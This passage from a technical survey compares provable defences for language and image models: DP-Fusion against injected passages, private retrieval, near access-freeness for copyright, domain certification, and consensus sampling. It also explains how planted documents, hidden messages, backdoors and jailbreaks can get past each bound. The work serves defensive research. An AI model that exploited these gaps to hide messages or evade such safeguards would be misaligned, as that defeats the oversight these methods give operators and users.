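Thareja and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about short passages from the court documents. It answered 98% correctly when given the original passages and 34% when the personal details were deleted. Guessing would give 25%. The next table shows these results alongside those of the injection test, which used different documents. The last column gives the longest text for which the square-root bound stays below 1 when q is one in a million.

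| Budget per token | Planted phrase appears | Correct answers | Longest text with a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 36% | 13,815 tokens |
| 0.01 | 0% | 37% | 1,381 tokens |
| 0.1 | not tested | 38% | 138 tokens |
| 1.0 | 0% | not tested | 13 tokens |
| 5.0 | 0.2% | 60% | 2 tokens |
| 10 | 12.8% | 85% | 1 token |
| No defence | 51.2% | 98% | none |

When the budget is small enough to guarantee anything about a full answer, the model makes almost no use of the marked text. This is acceptable if the answer doesn't depend on that text, but a search system usually retrieves a web page because it might contain the answer.

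The guarantee also depends on correct marking. Unmarked text stays in both runs, as does the user's own request, so DP-Fusion does not protect against users who ask for something harmful. Software usually marks personal details. When Thareja and colleagues replaced the human labels with an automatic tagger that often missed identification codes, attack success at a budget of 0.01 rose from about 27% to 38%.

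In the injection test, the defence removed only the poisoned passage from the baseline. A real provider doesn't know which passage is poisoned and would have to mark every untrusted one. DP-Fusion can treat each passage as a separate group, but this requires one more model run per group for every token. Each run also includes only one marked passage, so the model can't combine facts from two of them. Long prompts require still more computation. *DP-MIND* (2026) finds that existing private methods don't systematically address prompts of a million tokens.

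*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids additional privacy loss for every token it generates. The system retrieves a set of documents, has the model answer the question from each one separately, and counts how many answers contain each word. Using Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release procedure, it releases the most common words if a noisy test shows a wide enough gap between the counts for the last word on the list and the next most common word. The model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords alone. This step is post-processing, so a longer answer causes no further privacy loss.

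The method was designed for privacy, but it should also limit the effect of a planted document, which can change only one of the separate answers and therefore can change each word's count by at most one. The method works for questions that a few keywords can answer. In the two datasets used, most correct answers are one to four tokens long.

### Near access-freeness

The square root in DP-Fusion's bound disappears if the limit applies to Rényi divergence of infinite order, which caps the ratio between the two probabilities of every single output. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used this measure to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. For each work C, they compare the model p with a safe model that trained without access to C. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every work C, prompt x and output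 y,

$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

Summing this bound over all outputs that closely resemble C shows that p is at most 2^k times as likely to copy C as a model that never saw C is to reproduce it by accident. For a long work, accidental reproduction should be extremely unlikely. Unlike differential privacy, which would restrict the trained model itself, near access-freeness restricts only the model's outputs, so the weights may contain the whole training set.

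Vyas and colleagues satisfy the definition without adding noise. They split the training data so that each work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and give every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. One of the models was trained without C, and the smaller probability can't exceed that model's probability. They then divide these minimums by their sum Z, which measures how much the two models overlap, so that the results add up to 1. Each output is therefore at most 1/Z times as likely as under the model trained without C, so k is log₂(1/Z).

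For example, suppose each model reproduces a work from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and the two models are otherwise identical. The minimum gives both works a probability of zero, so the combined model never reproduces either. Z is 0.5, so k is one bit.

The minimum is hard to compute over whole texts or images, so a second algorithm, CP-k, uses rejection sampling. It draws outputs from any given model until it finds one whose probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model. If it accepts a fraction ν of the draws, the guarantee holds with a bound of k + log₂(1/ν) bits.

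Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10 and trained an image generator that often reproduced them. CP-k with a threshold of 500 rejected 3.5% of the generator's outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The method guarantees that no image is more than about 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as it would be under the safe baseline. That factor is large, but a typical CIFAR-10 picture has a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰ under a good model, so the probability of an exact copy is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The calculation doesn't cover the enormous number of possible near copies.

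Vyas and colleagues also combined two language models with 350 million parameters each, one token at a time. The average k was 0.228 per token, about 7% of the average uncertainty in the next token, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. If every passage matched these averages, access to the work would raise the probability of a 100-token passage by a factor of at most 2^23, or 23 bits, compared with about 320 bits of uncertainty in the passage. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind this estimate don't strictly hold.

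### Why near access-freeness can fail

The value of k depends on the prompt and can be very large for some prompts. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) uses this to build a model that meets the guarantee of Vyas and colleagues' minimum rule but still reproduces its training data. Suppose a user describes the ideas of a book without quoting it. The model that trained on the book reproduces it with probability 1. The other model spreads its probability over many texts and gives the book 10⁻³⁰. The minimum is then 10⁻³⁰ for the book and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 1 and the combined model reproduces it. The guarantee still holds, with a k of about 100 bits.

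A fixed k doesn't solve the problem either, because each answer can reveal up to k bits. Cohen proves that for any k above zero there is a k-near access-free model from which a user can rebuild the whole training set by asking enough questions.

Cohen also collects earlier criticism. Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi attacked a version of CP-k and got it to reproduce protected works, though their implementation differed from the original. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object that the definition misreads the law, since it is no defence that one could have copied the work from somewhere else. Removing every duplicate and derivative of every work from a large model's training data is also unrealistic.

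The alternative that Cohen proposes goes back to differential privacy. If training is ε-private and each protected work influences only one item in a dataset with N such works, a user's chance of copying is at most about e^ε N β. Here β is the chance that the same user would copy with a model that never saw the work. The limit covers repeated questions, because it concerns whatever the user finally produces. It is a demanding limit, though. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen's text gives 10⁻⁶ for this case, which doesn't match the formula.)

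### Domain certification

CP-k keeps sampling until it accepts an output, so if the model almost never produces an acceptable output for a given prompt, the few that pass get all the probability. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence on the prompt by stopping after a set number of tries. Its reference model never reads the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to influence it.

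Their aim is to keep a chatbot on its subject, so that nobody can talk a health assistant into helping with tax fraud. They train a small guide model G only on text from the intended domain. Their algorithm, VALID, has a large model L write an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x, and accepts the answer if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y). After T rejected answers it declines to respond. For every possible prompt x, the system M then satisfies

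$$M(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

On each try, the system returns y with probability L(y | x) if y passes the test, which requires L(y | x) to be at most 2^(kN) G(y), and with probability zero otherwise. The probability of returning y within T tries is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) G(y). Emde and colleagues call this limit for a single answer an atomic certificate. A domain certificate at level ε means that the limit is at most ε for every answer in a forbidden set.

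For medical questions, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million parameters. The forbidden set was a sample of answers to non-medical questions. Without a certificate, the system scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a medical test. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. An item counted as correct if L chose the right option and VALID accepted a correct written answer from the dataset, so the scores don't directly measure the system's own written answers.

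The certificate limits the chance of each forbidden answer separately, not the chance of producing any forbidden answer at all. For an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, Emde and colleagues recommend a certificate at about 10⁻⁹. That is strict enough for one particular string of words, but if there are a billion ways to word advice on tax fraud, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the certificate doesn't rule out a system that gives such advice every time.

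Adding up the limits gives a bound for the whole set, but probably not a useful one. For answers of N tokens, the chance of any forbidden answer is at most 2^(kN) T times the guide's total probability for all of them. The threshold that best separated medical answers from others was k = 5.35, so 2^(kN) is about 10³² for 20 tokens. To make the bound useful, the guide would have to assign all forbidden 20-token answers a combined probability below 10⁻³², which is implausible for a small model that gives every word some probability at every step.

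Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, it can't account for whether an answer fits the question. It treats "Once a year" the same way whether the question is about tax returns or showers, though the answer is good only for tax returns. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often fails to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine without making its medical advice safe.

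### Consensus sampling

VALID requires a trusted reference model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that some of the available models are safe, not that anyone knows which. It addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture or a deliberate flaw in a long program.

Suppose there are m models and at least s of them are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output y from it, and asks every model how probable y is. It returns y with probability

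$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } m \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If it has returned nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

In an example with three models, two are safe. If both safe models give an output a probability of 0.01 and the bad model gives it zero, the ratio is 0.005/0.0067, so the algorithm returns the output 75% of the times it is drawn. If the bad model draws a hidden message to which it gives a probability of 1 and the safe models each give 10⁻⁹, the ratio is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the algorithm almost never returns the message.

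For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of returning y is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. This is at most y's average probability under the s safest models, and running R rounds multiplies the chance by at most R. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, because the bound holds for every set of outputs. An adversary who controls the other models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information through one answer.

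A low abstention rate requires the safe models to overlap. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the upper limit on the risk is then 44 times the safe models' risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts. Two sources used the image model Janus-Pro-7B to generate ordinary pictures, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and the abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But with 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model and so overlapped perfectly, which means the experiment didn't test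 the method's main difficulty, limited overlap between safe sources.

Two independently trained models can overlap very little on long text. Suppose that at each position they choose between the same two words, one model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Their overlap is 0.8 for one word, about 0.04 for 100 words, and about one in 20,000 for 400 words. If the group also included a third, hostile model, a 400-word answer would pass about once in 40,000 rounds, and allowing that many rounds would make the guarantee almost useless. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

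*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities when sampling fails, to identify models that are unsafe for a given task.

### Whether an attacker can move the reference

All four kinds of bound hold for every prompt, but most compare the system with a reference given the same prompt. An attack that works on the reference can therefore also work on the system without violating the bound. In the table, q is the reference's probability of a harmful event.

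| Method | Reference | Limit | What the reference must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Fusion | The same model without the marked text | √(e^D q) | The user's request and all unmarked text are harmless |
| Near access-freeness | A model that never saw the work | 2^k q, where k can depend on the prompt | Its training data contain no copy or derivative of the work |
| Domain certification | A small model that never reads the prompt | 2^(kN) T G(y) for each answer y | It gives forbidden answers very low probability |
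| Consensus sampling | The s safest of m models | Rq | At least s models are safe on this prompt, and they overlap |

Under near access-freeness, a user who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for a copy will get one, because the safe model would copy it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

The same limitation makes consensus sampling easier to defeat with a jailbreak than with a backdoor. An attacker using a backdoor has to plant the same one in more than m − s models, whereas a jailbreak can work on many models at once without the attacker tampering with any of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that current language models are often vulnerable to such jailbreaks.
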